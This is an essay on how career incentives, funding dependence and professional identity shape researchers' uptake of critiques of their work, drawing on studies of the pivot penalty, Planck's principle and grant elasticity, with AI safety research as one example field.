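# How career incentives and professional identity affect whether researchers accept criticism of their research paths

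## What does it mean for a researcher to accept a critique, and what can stand in the way?

Scientists and engineers usually build a career around one line of work. They learn its methods, publish on it, raise money for it and become known for it. When critics argue that the whole line rests on a mistake, leads nowhere or does harm, the people working on it have to decide how to respond. Sociologists, historians and economists of science have studied such decisions since the mid-twentieth century. Researchers now face the same decisions in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them.

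The German physicist Max Planck faced a decision of this kind in 1900, at the age of 42. While studying the relationship between heat and light, he had proposed an equation that agreed with classical physics. Then, according to *Science Advances By Funerals*, a short essay in the online science magazine Edge, he learned to his dismay that new experimental results contradicted it. He quickly worked out another equation that fitted the data but was hard to reconcile with traditional ideas. It became one of the first building blocks of quantum theory.

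A *research path*, such as Planck's work on heat and light, is the problem, methods and assumptions on which a researcher has built several years of work. A *critique* is an argument or finding that the path itself is mistaken, unproductive or harmful, and *uptake* is what the researcher does with it. An objection is only a correction if the researcher can fix the fault without changing the path. At the time, it can be hard to tell a critique from a correction. For example, measurements that contradicted one formula looked like a correction, and Planck responded with a better formula. It became clear only later that the measurements also conflicted with the classical assumptions behind his work.

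### Four levels of uptake

"Accepting" a critique can mean at least four things, each of which asks more of the researcher than the one before:

1. The researcher understands the critique well enough to restate it in terms that the critic would recognise.
2. The researcher concedes it, in private or in public, at least in part.
3. The researcher adjusts the work, for instance by dropping an assumption or changing a method.
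4. The researcher leaves the path for another.

People stop at every one of these steps. Ernest Jones, a follower and biographer of Sigmund Freud, understood a critique but never conceded it. Freud held that all small boys form the attachment to their mothers that he called the Oedipus complex. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski studied the Trobriand Islanders of the South Pacific, among whom mothers and uncles raised the children and biological fathers had little or no contact with them. He reported family relations very different from those in Freud's Vienna. According to *Scientists with Half-closed Minds* (Stevenson, 2008), Jones insisted from his London office that Freud was right and reprimanded Malinowski for faulty observation. The psychiatrist Ian Stevenson, who first published this essay in 1958, wanted a hearing for parapsychology and gathered cases in which the doubters had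 been wrong. So the anecdote illustrates a stopping point but is poor evidence of how often people stop there.

Researchers may also accept a critique and later take it back. *Emergence of conformist thinking under strong paradigmatic pressure* (2019) includes an interview with a sociologist, "Dr. D", about the relativity of motion, which complicates the usual contrast between an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred system. The argument surprised Dr. D, but he seemed to understand and accept it, perhaps partly out of deference to the interviewers. A few days later, after talking with other teachers who were not specialists either, he wrote to take most of it back. He called his reasons ideological, because he saw the Sun-centred system as a symbol of the victory of science over religious dogma. If someone can change his mind back within days when none of his own research is at stake, a researcher's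 agreement at a seminar is weak evidence of what they will think a month later.

Conceding is even easier when the fault belongs to a whole field. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked about the movement's big mistakes. Their answers included insularity, too little independent thought, and helping to set off a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them. Experts who gave such answers reached the level of conceding, but the answers don't show whether they changed anything in their own work afterwards.

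Planck adjusted his work and stayed with his problem. But researchers can also adjust their work without agreeing with the criticism. In 1953 the physicist Murray Gell-Mann submitted a paper on a puzzling group of subatomic particles to *Physical Review*. The editors rejected his term "curious particles" and then "strange particles", so the paper appeared with "new unstable particles". *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) reports the episode from Gell-Mann's own account. Gell-Mann changed the wording without conceding the point, and the work won him a Nobel Prize in 1969. Similarly, a researcher whose grant runs out may leave a path they still believe in. In both cases, someone who looked only at the publications would misjudge what the researcher believed.

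### From Planck's remark to Barber's paper

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) observe in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that older scientists have not generally been slower to accept new theories when anyone has checked. This counts against *Planck's principle*, the claim that a new scientific idea wins without convincing its opponents, because the "opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with the idea. Planck wrote this late in life. His own conduct in 1900 fits it badly, and the Edge essay attributes the remark to his irritation with conservative colleagues.

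The American sociologist Bernard Barber turned the complaint into a research topic in "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", published in *Science* in September 1961. Barber pointed out that scholars had written at length about religious and ideological opposition to science but had given much less scrutiny to opposition from scientists. Embarrassment may explain some of the neglect, since open-mindedness is among the strongest values in science and, as Campanario notes, following Barber, episodes of resistance clash with it. The historian of science I. B. Cohen called Barber's study of resistance "very original and insightful" in a review that Garfield (1992) introduced and printed in *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science*.

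Barber divided the sources of resistance into cultural and social ones. The cultural sources were scientists' existing theories, their ideas about proper method (a distrust of mathematics, for example) and their religious beliefs. The social sources were the discoverer's professional standing, the borders between specialties, and the influence of schools of thought and of seniority. Leading botanists did not take Gregor Mendel's work on heredity seriously because he had too little standing, and physicians resisted Louis Pasteur because he was a chemist working in medicine.

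Most of the scientists Barber described were judging someone else's discovery. Researchers who hear a critique of their own path are judging years of their own work, and their salary often depends on it. Three forces therefore affect their response more directly than they affected the botanists who judged Mendel's work.

### Funding, career stage and identity

*Funding dependence* is reliance on an employer, funder or shareholding that stands to gain or lose from the outcome of the research. Its clearest effect is on what researchers can do. Research needs staff, computing power and office space, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* describes funding as usually a prerequisite for starting or continuing AI safety research, whether in industry, in a university or independently. A researcher may fully accept a critique and still be unable to pay for the alternative. Funding dependence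 also affects what researchers are willing to say. Stevenson had heard a number of scientists admit that they adjusted their applications, their reports and sometimes their projects to what they thought a grant committee expected. He added that their fears were often unjustified or exaggerated, so a committee can have this effect without asking for anything.

Whether money also changes what people believe is harder to establish. Martin (1978), an applied mathematician, used a dispute over the ozone layer as evidence in *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour*. In the late 1960s, the standard theory predicted about twice as much ozone in the stratosphere as instruments found. In 1970, the chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that nitrogen oxides destroyed the surplus, and few people took notice. A year later, Harold Johnston published on the same chemistry and added that exhaust from supersonic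 airliners might thin the ozone layer, just as the US government was about to decide whether to support such aircraft. His paper caused a fierce controversy, and many of those who rejected its conclusion about aircraft also attacked the chemistry they had earlier let pass. Martin attributed the difference in reaction to the business and government interests behind the aircraft.

That inference has gaps. A claim that a large public decision depends on deserves closer checking than one of academic interest, so some of the controversy would have arisen even if nobody had a stake in the outcome. Martin also concedes in a footnote that Crutzen had warned about aircraft exhaust slightly before Johnston, to little effect, so the threat to the aircraft cannot by itself explain the different receptions.

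Career stage may affect what researchers believe. The mathematician Stephen Smale, in slides titled *obstructions to new ideas*, suggested that a scientist's view of the field matures early, around age 30, much as a speaker's first language does. Later ideas then fall outside that framework almost by definition, and the scientist tends to reject them. Career stage may also affect what researchers say and do. *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* points out that Albert Einstein did his best work as an unknown patent clerk, with no reputation to lose by promoting radical ideas. It also suggests that people challenge recognised experts less often, in which case some critiques never reach senior researchers. Both accounts rest on analogy and anecdote. Neither considers that junior researchers, who have little reputation to lose, have plenty of reason to keep quiet when they need a reference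 and a next contract.

*Professional identity* is a researcher's sense of being a certain kind of expert and the group membership that goes with it. It mainly affects whether researchers believe a critique, because criticism of their path can feel like criticism of them. When Thomas Cech found that RNA could speed up chemical reactions, which biochemists thought only proteins could do, enzymologists were outraged by his use of the words "catalysis" and "enzyme-like". All three referees of a paper that he and Brenda Bass sent to *Nature* attacked those terms. Campanario takes this account from Cech's Nobel lecture, so it gives only Cech's side. The referees had a point, because a catalyst, strictly speaking, comes out of a reaction unchanged, and the RNA that Cech first studied cut a piece out of itself. Identity also affects what researchers say, since those who agree with a critic may have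 to say so in front of colleagues. Dr. D, for example, changed his answer after talking to his colleagues.

Career incentives and professional identity often work together to discourage researchers from accepting criticism. *Common sense*, an article on what experts can learn from folk knowledge, describes a scientist who notices a promising avenue outside their own field. Pointing out that avenue could make the scientist's own work look misguided, reduce the chances to present it and cut off its funding, so the scientist has a self-interested reason not to look.

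### Who works in AI safety, and who pays them

AI safety is a small field, with roughly 1,100 people working full time in 2025 at organisations that focus on it, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These estimates are rough and miss many academics who do similar work under another label. Some researchers work at *frontier AI companies* such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models and pay their own safety staff, often partly in shares. Others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or for governments, as at the UK's AI Security Institute. Philanthropies fund much of the nonprofit work and some of the university work. The largest has long been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient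 Giving in late 2025. Safety staff are a small minority inside the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) estimated that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

### Changing minds and changing members

Suppose a company employs 100 researchers, 30 of whom think its work is dangerous. If 20 of those 30 resign, the share of worried staff falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent (10 of the remaining 80), although nobody has changed their mind. This is a *selection effect*, a pattern caused by who enters, stays in or leaves a group. If nobody had resigned but their salaries had gradually led 18 of the 30 to stop worrying, the share would have fallen by about as much, through *influence* on the people themselves. A single staff survey cannot show which of the two happened. That requires following the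 same people over time, including those who leave.

Planck's principle holds that a field's views change because its members change. Azoulay and colleagues found a similar pattern in the life sciences, where outsiders, rather than rivals already in the subfield, took over after an eminent scientist's early death. AI safety is selective about new members, with many of its training fellowships accepting fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. McLean notes that all the experts interviewed were already at least partly persuaded that AI could threaten human existence. Agreement on that point within such a group may reflect the evidence, pressure from colleagues or who had chosen to apply.

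### Motivated and reasonable persistence

A researcher who hears a critique and carries on may be engaged in *motivated reasoning*, which means letting the conclusion they want shape how they weigh the evidence. Or they may know the work better than the critic and have good grounds to think the critic is wrong. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* draws a similar distinction among the reasons scientists disagree. It treats company payments for a convenient opinion as indefensible, and the habit of defending one's own theory at all costs as dubious. It accepts that scientists can validly disagree because they differ in depth of understanding or type of expertise, or because the question is still open.

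The two kinds of persistence look alike from outside. Stevenson tells of the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton explaining quaternions, his new system of numbers, to George Airy. Hamilton said he had studied the matter for many months and was certain of it. Airy replied that he had thought about it for two or three minutes and there was nothing to it. Hamilton was right to persist, and engineers now use quaternions to describe rotations. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer often heard that their scanning tunnelling microscope should not have worked in principle. They built it anyway and shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Physics.

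Such stories make persistence look better than it is. Campanario collected accounts of resistance from people who later won Nobel Prizes, which leaves out researchers who held out just as long and turned out to be wrong. The conservatism that delayed the winners also has benefits. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* credits caution in peer review with keeping errors out of the literature, but acknowledges that it can also block legitimate progress.

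Even refusing to read the evidence is sometimes defensible. Stevenson cites a survey on extrasensory perception in which all the psychologists who replied had firm views, but fewer than one in five had studied the original reports. Stevenson took this as a sign of closed minds. A psychologist could have answered that the claim contradicted too much established knowledge to merit the time, and most scientists still reject extrasensory perception. The danger is that dismissing a critique unread feels the same whether the critique is weak or merely unwelcome.

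Whether a researcher holds welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard is a better guide than whether they persist. In the ozone dispute, someone who read Crutzen's chemistry in 1970 without objecting and then attacked it in 1971 needed to explain the change, while someone who first encountered it in Johnston's paper had no such change to explain.

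## What does it cost a researcher to change direction?

A researcher can weigh a critique fairly, accept it, and still have too much to lose by acting on it. *Switching cost* is the output, income, standing and skill that a researcher loses by changing research path. Most attempts to measure it use citations, because publication databases record them for millions of people. A few use grant money.

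### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, made the largest of these measurements. The version that *Nature* published in 2025 covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. For each paper, the team counted which journals its references came from, and compared that mix with the journals the author had cited over the previous three years. If R is the list of counts for the earlier papers and R′ the list for the new one, then

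pivot size = 1 − (R · R′) / (‖R‖ ‖R′‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Pivot size is 0 when the mix of journals stays the same and 1 when no journal appears in both lists. Suppose an author has always taken half their references from journal A and half from journal B. If half the references in their next paper come from A and half from a new journal, C, the pivot size is 0.5. Moves of that size are ordinary. The median pivot size for papers in 2020, excluding those on COVID-19, was 0.60.

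The team called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. High-impact papers made up 7.4 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, but only 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. Part of that gap could arise because weaker researchers move more often, so the team also compared each researcher's papers with the same person's other papers. The closest papers were then 2.1 percentage points more likely to be high-impact and the furthest 1.8 points less likely. This reduces the gap from 5.2 points to 3.9, so differences between the researchers who move and those who don't fail to explain about three-quarters of it.

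Inventors face a similar penalty when they change direction. Patents closest to an inventor's earlier work were high-impact 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for those furthest from it. The penalty has grown over the past five decades in 88 per cent of the 154 scientific fields the team examined. They think narrower specialisation is a likely reason, since people with narrower expertise have to move further from what they know to work on something new.

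A researcher who changes direction loses both reputation and specialist knowledge, and the two losses call for different remedies. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, which had much the same readers, the penalty for moving was about 28 per cent less steep. Reputation therefore seems to explain some of the penalty, but most of it remains. Stock market investors, who know little about an inventor's standing among colleagues, also valued the patents furthest from an inventor's earlier work 29 per cent below the closest. Lost knowledge may help explain the rest. Researchers who had moved far from their earlier work combined prior research in unusual ways more often than others did, but they drew less on the combinations that specialists in the area already relied on.

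The penalty rises steadily the further researchers move from their previous work. It may be small for dropping an assumption or changing a method, and it is largest for leaving the research path. A researcher who agrees with a far-reaching critique therefore has a reason to make only a modest adjustment in response.

### Retractions and the pandemic

Researchers usually change topics by choice, and those who do may already have been running out of ideas in the old one. To get around this problem, Hill and colleagues looked at outside events that pushed researchers away from their topics or pulled them toward new ones.

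To study researchers who were pushed to change direction, the team used 13,456 retractions between 1975 and 2019. They identified 146,744 researchers who had cited one of these papers before its retraction but had not written it, and compared them with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 2.5 percentage points relative to the second, and their share of high-impact papers fell by 0.4 points. Among the 16,413 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivot size rose by 3.7 points and the share of high-impact papers fell by 0.7 points.

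Retractions are the closest thing to criticism in these data, and even researchers who had repeatedly cited a retracted paper changed direction only slightly more, on average, than the comparison group. Many of them may have had no need to change because the paper was marginal to their work. The fall in impact is also hard to interpret, because researchers who lose a result they were building on may do weaker work for a while even if they don't change direction.

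A researcher who stayed may also have accepted the retraction in full and found that the rest of the work still held. All the citation and grant data on switching measure what researchers lose by switching, and cannot show whether a researcher believed a critique. *Research topic choice*, a literature review, lists the costs of entering and switching topics among the gaps in current knowledge, along with the mismatch between researchers' stated reasons for their choices and what they do.

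COVID-19 pulled researchers into a new field. Almost nobody had worked on coronaviruses before 2020, yet by May of that year 4.5 per cent of all new scientific papers were about the pandemic. These papers had a median pivot size of 0.82. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, the team compared 83,000 of them with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. Because the papers were too recent for citation counts, the team judged them by the past record of the journals that accepted them.

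COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals on average, as one would expect given the demand for answers. But the further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the worse their COVID-19 papers did. The 45 per cent of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared in weaker journals, on average, than papers on other subjects by researchers who had stayed relatively close to their earlier work. Researchers worked on COVID-19 papers in larger teams than usual and more often with new collaborators. Both were associated with higher impact, but neither they nor having a grant removed the penalty for pivoting.

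### How long the penalty lasts

The finding published in *Nature* is about single papers rather than whole careers, which was part of what troubled a reviewer for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer praised the breadth of the data but thought the team had under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the pattern, and questioned the use of journals in place of fields.

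The last objection is the easiest to answer, because the team found much the same penalty when they sorted references by field. The objection about timing is harder. The team tried longer and shorter periods for counting citations, which accounts for papers that win recognition slowly, but not for researchers who do poor work for three years in a new field and good work for the next twenty. Comparing those later papers with the researcher's previous three years of work would class them as similar, so their success would count in favour of staying put. Results were similar when the team compared each paper with all of an author's earlier work, but they did not track how individual moves eventually turned out, and they name longer-run shifts as a subject for future research. Dashun Wang, one of the study's leaders, told Physics World that changing direction carries a penalty "at least initially".

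By contrast, a study of physicists found that among those who changed topic, a larger change went with higher impact. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes how Tao Jia and colleagues split the papers of more than 14,000 authors into an earlier and a later set, measured how far the topics differed, and checked whether citations had risen. The comparison requires a later set of papers, so it leaves out anyone whose move failed and who stopped publishing.

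An example in *Become a better you* (2021) explains much of the disagreement in this literature. One scientist publishes eight papers on topic A and then eight on topic B, while another alternates between A and B sixteen times. The first switches only once but changes direction for good, whereas the second switches constantly and ends up where they began. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) counted switches from paper to paper and found that physicists who switched more often had fewer citations per paper. That result mostly describes people like the second scientist, but someone who leaves a path because of a critique resembles the first.

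Past success complicates the comparison further. Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found that successful scientists switch less. Once they allowed for this, the negative link between frequent switching and later citations disappeared from their physics data. The researchers who did best switched often but only to neighbouring topics, and earned up to 19 per cent more citations per later paper than others. This broadly fits the pivot penalty, since short moves carry little penalty and a series of them may add up to a large change of topic.

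Citation counts also miss some of what science gains when researchers change topic. Yang (2025), in *Unraveling topic switching and innovation in science*, studied 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020. The study measured disruption, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without also citing the older work it built on. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an increase of one standard deviation in switching made papers 39 per cent more likely to be disruptive. Switching also declined over the period. Zeng and colleagues had reported that it was becoming more common, but they counted how often physicists changed topic, while Yang measured how far new papers departed from old ones. Both trends can hold if scientists now change topic more often but move a shorter distance each time.

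Together, the pivot penalty and Yang's result suggest a conflict of interest between researchers and their fields. A researcher who moves far from earlier work can expect fewer citations, but the field may gain work that opens a new line of research. Neither study shows that making researchers move would produce that benefit, since those who chose to switch may have had better ideas.

### When staying is the costly choice

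Sometimes a field changes direction and the researchers who don't change with it are worse off. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognising images by a wide margin, and within a few years machine learning turned from older statistical methods to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in the decade before the change. They scored from 0 to 100 how closely the content of each year's papers resembled that of the person's earlier ones.

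Before 2013, that score had almost no relationship with citations. Afterwards, a researcher whose papers were 10 points closer to their old work ranked about two percentiles lower in citations, but published about 0.3 more papers a year at the two conferences. The citation effect is small, and researchers chose for themselves whether to persist. Still, staying can look like success to a researcher, because they publish more papers even as other people lose interest in the work. Researchers with a record of success adapted more slowly.

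This need not contradict the pivot penalty. A machine learning researcher who took up neural networks but kept citing papers from the same conferences would barely count as pivoting on a measure based on where references were published. The same researcher would have moved a long way on Bao and colleagues' measure, which uses titles and abstracts. Deep learning also offered newcomers a growing audience, which most research areas do not.

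### The price in grant money

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for proposals on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Scientists who consider applying must weigh the chance of a grant against the trouble of changing direction. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers used these decisions to infer how scientists make this trade-off.

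Scientists would expect roughly $4 million to make a project 30 per cent different from their earlier work, according to Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019). Changes of that size are common in the data, and the sum exceeds any of NIH's usual grants. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a shift of one standard deviation would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The two figures use different units and can't be compared directly, but both are large for what Myers regards as small changes of topic. The amount of funding on offer also mattered much less to applicants than how well the topic fit their existing work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the top 1 per cent of scientists for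 similarity to the advertised topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These sums are research budgets, not pay, and they reflect every reason a scientist might have for staying away, including the need to retrain and the belief that their present topic matters more. A scientist who thinks a funder's priorities are wrong and one who agrees with them but can't face learning new methods would both look expensive to move.

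Myers also measured the effect of winning a targeted grant by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the advertised topic. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the grants apparently led few scientists to change direction permanently. Myers knew of no grant intended only to let a laboratory change its focus. Targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost to the funder, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

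### Why safe projects dominate

Changing direction is risky partly because new work often fails. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied whether the risk is worth taking. They used 6.5 million biomedical abstracts and treated two chemicals as linked whenever they appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of links repeated ones already in the literature, 12.4 per cent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 per cent involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly changed, although the number of unexplored combinations grew enormously.

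Riskier work was cited more when it was published. Articles containing only repeats received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. But a project that fails usually produces no article. For a researcher who wants as many citations as possible, a new link is worth attempting only if its chance of success is at least 76 per cent of a repeat's (8.38/11.00). For a new chemical, the figure is 65 per cent. If nine in ten repeat projects reach publication, a project seeking a new link has to succeed about 69 per cent of the time, and one with a new chemical about 58 per cent.

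Foster and colleagues concluded that caution is usually the better strategy because they thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed often enough to justify the risk. They had no data on failed projects, so this conclusion rests on their judgement. They suggest that scientists who take risks anyway are hoping for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 different prizes had indeed taken such risks more often than typical scientists, but we can't tell from the winners how many others took the same risks and failed.

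The higher citations for novel work are compatible with the pivot penalty because Foster and colleagues studied work that was new to the field, while Hill and colleagues studied work that was new to the person doing it. A chemist can introduce a new compound without leaving their specialty. The pivot penalty applies to researchers who move into an area that other people already know better.

Institutional policy and rational choice could each explain why researchers are cautious. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* attributes the caution to institutions, giving the example of a young researcher who must publish often and so prefers incremental experiments. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices at Stanford, told Inside Science that observational work by the same group could not establish whether policy or rational choice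 led to conservative experiments. The two may be hard to separate, because the rational choice depends on when someone will judge the results.

### Years left and years lost

A simple calculation shows how much the date of that judgement matters. Suppose a researcher's present path yields s a year, in whatever mix of papers, income and standing they care about. A new path would yield nothing for k years while they retrain, and w a year after that. If T years remain, staying yields sT and switching yields w(T − k). Switching pays only if

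w/s > T/(T − k)

A researcher who needs three years to retrain and has 30 years left needs a new path only 11 per cent better than the old one to make up for the lost time. With five years left, the new path has to be two and a half times as good. A researcher whose results are judged after two years can't gain by switching, however good the new path is, because it won't have produced any results by then.

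The calculation changes if the researcher can keep up half their old output while retraining, or if the new path has only an even chance of working and otherwise yields nothing:

| Years left | No output for 3 years | Half output for 3 years | No output, even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.21 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 5.00 |
| 2 | never | never | never |

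*How many times better than the old path the new one must be*

T is the time until the judgement that counts, which may come before the end of a career. A 30-year-old on a five-year contract and a 60-year-old who will retire at 65 both have a T of five years, so they face the same threshold. Short contracts and approaching retirement can therefore affect behaviour in the same way, even if the two people think differently about the critique. The 30-year-old may have decades to benefit from a new path, but can't count on them because of the contract. By this measure, a tenured mid-career researcher is the most able to change direction, though tenure and age have other effects too.

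How much a researcher gives up by switching depends as much on the present yield, s, as on time. A doctoral student with no publications gives up little, while a professor with a large laboratory gives up a lot. This may be one reason the more successful machine learning researchers were slower to take up deep learning.

A critique changes this calculation only if it changes s or w, which both depend largely on what employers, journals and funders reward. If it persuades these institutions, the old path starts to yield less and leaving becomes easier. If it persuades only the researcher, the papers and grants keep coming as before, and a researcher who cares mainly about those does best to continue with work they no longer believe in.

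## Do established researchers resist new ideas more than young ones?

A researcher close to retirement has little time to benefit from a new research path, so they may stay on the old one whatever they think of the criticism. Planck's principle is the stronger claim that critics rarely persuade established scientists at all. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) quotes a less famous version, in which Planck wrote that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul". If Planck was right, a scientist's year of birth should help predict whether they accept a new theory, and several scholars have tested this.

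### Tests of Planck's principle

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle in a 1978 paper in *Science* by studying how British scientists received Charles Darwin's theory of evolution after 1859. They found that age made only a minor difference. Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker re-examined the principle in 1995, and Azoulay and colleagues cite their paper among those that found little support for it. The philosopher of science Brad Wray wrote in 2023 that "Planck's principle is a myth", as quoted in Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities.

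Diamond's 1980 paper tested whether age affected acceptance of cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. Diamond classified 117 people as cliometricians or non-cliometricians and compared their years of birth. The link with age was statistically significant, but age explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in acceptance.

A figure like that is compatible with a visible gap between age groups. If 33 of a field's 50 younger members and 17 of its 50 older members accept a new method, age group explains about 10 per cent of the variance in acceptance. Even so, guessing each member's view from their age group would be wrong for 34 of the 100.

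Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, the opposite of the pattern Planck described. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that older geologists had more secure jobs and so risked less by holding an unorthodox opinion. That is plausible, but older geologists also had more experience and higher standing, so Messeri's finding can't isolate the effect of job security.

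Age explained little in any of these cases. But the new idea won in all of them, which limits what we can learn from them about criticism in general. Azoulay and colleagues point out that theories on this scale are rare, and that researchers have much to lose by resisting or ignoring them once they arrive. They expected rank to matter more in the ordinary disputes of a settled field, where no overwhelming new evidence forces a decision.

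Samples of people who accepted a successful theory can also mislead. Diamond also tested the theory of marginal utility, using an existing list of economists who had accepted it, but considered the result of questionable value. One reason was that the economists on the list were between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, which made them all too young to have been the elderly opponents Planck described.

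Accepting a theory can also require little change to a scientist's own work. A geologist could agree that continents move and go on mapping the same rocks. These tests mostly measure whether scientists accepted a theory, so they are weaker evidence of whether older scientists were as willing as younger ones to give up their own research path.

### Separating persuasion from turnover

Sobchuk and Beheim describe the evidence on Planck's principle as mixed, and think that inconsistent definitions are partly to blame. Some scholars count generational change as the arrival of new people, others as the departure of old ones. The two anthropologists borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology that keeps arrivals, departures and changes of mind apart:

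RΔφ = i(φ_I − φ) − e(φ_E − φ) + rδ

Here φ is the share of a field that holds some view at the start, and Δφ is the change in that share. The share is φ_I among newcomers and φ_E among those who leave. The numbers who enter, leave and remain, as fractions of the field's original size, are i, e and r. R is the field's final size divided by its original size, and δ is the average change among those who remain.

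In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 40 accept a critique. Over ten years, 20 people leave, only two of whom had accepted it, and another 20 join, 16 of whom accept it. Eight of the 80 who stay change their minds and accept it. Acceptance rises from 40 to 62 per cent. Of those 22 points, newcomers account for eight, departures for six and changes of mind for eight. Under the pure form of Planck's principle, changes of mind would account for close to zero.

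Sobchuk and Beheim applied the equation to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction that 6,177 authors published between 1850 and 1940. The arrival and departure of authors changed the topics more than individual authors' changes of subject did, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. This is weak evidence about scientists, because novelists aren't expected to abandon a subject when the evidence turns against it. The same calculation would suit a scientific controversy well, but it would require repeated surveys of the same people, which are much rarer than publication records.

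### When a star scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues studied what happens to a field when an eminent scientist dies. They identified 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 per cent of the relevant workforce. Scientists counted as elite if they had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to the national academies, or had won major early-career awards. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

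The team then needed to define each star's subfields without relying on citations or collaborations. They took every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the position biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they used an algorithm from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, to find other articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. For example, a 1998 *Science* paper by the yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, led to a subfield of 72 related articles. The 452 scientists had 3,076 such subfields, most of them very narrow.

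A subfield may grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to a star's death, so the team matched each of these papers with papers by stars who were still alive. The matched papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, and the two stars' ages differed by no more than five years. One match for the Herskowitz paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields, and the two groups of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths.

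The method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts one change from another. If publications rose by 10 per cent in the subfields that lost a star and by 4 per cent over the same years in the comparison subfields, the estimated effect of the death would be roughly 6 per cent. The team left out the star's own papers so that the loss of one productive author would not by itself lower the count.

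Relative to the comparison group, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield after the death, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Both effects grew with time, and within five years the extra papers from non-collaborators had offset the collaborators' decline. NIH grants followed much the same pattern. The results also held for sudden deaths alone, which no one could have prepared for.

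Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. These people were not necessarily young, and their total output did not increase, so they probably shifted effort from other topics. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent in biomedicine rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter fell slightly.

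The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, using more recent ideas and citing more research from outside it. They did not necessarily refute the star. When the team used a citation index to check whether the new work displaced earlier work, they found no radical break. This looks more like a field taking up new methods after the star's death than one in which a suppressed critique finally wins.

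### Why outsiders stayed away

Azoulay and colleagues found almost no sign that stars were using their power over money and journals to keep rivals out, though they had expected this might be happening. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three had edited journals.

The team therefore favour a less sinister explanation, that outsiders don't want to challenge a luminary. In support, they found that the effect was larger when the star had been more eminent. Non-collaborators' output rose by about 18 per cent after the death of a star who had received more NIH funding than the sample median, but by only about 1 per cent if the star had received less. When the team split the sample by citations instead, the rises were about 13 per cent for the more cited stars and 4 per cent for the less cited.

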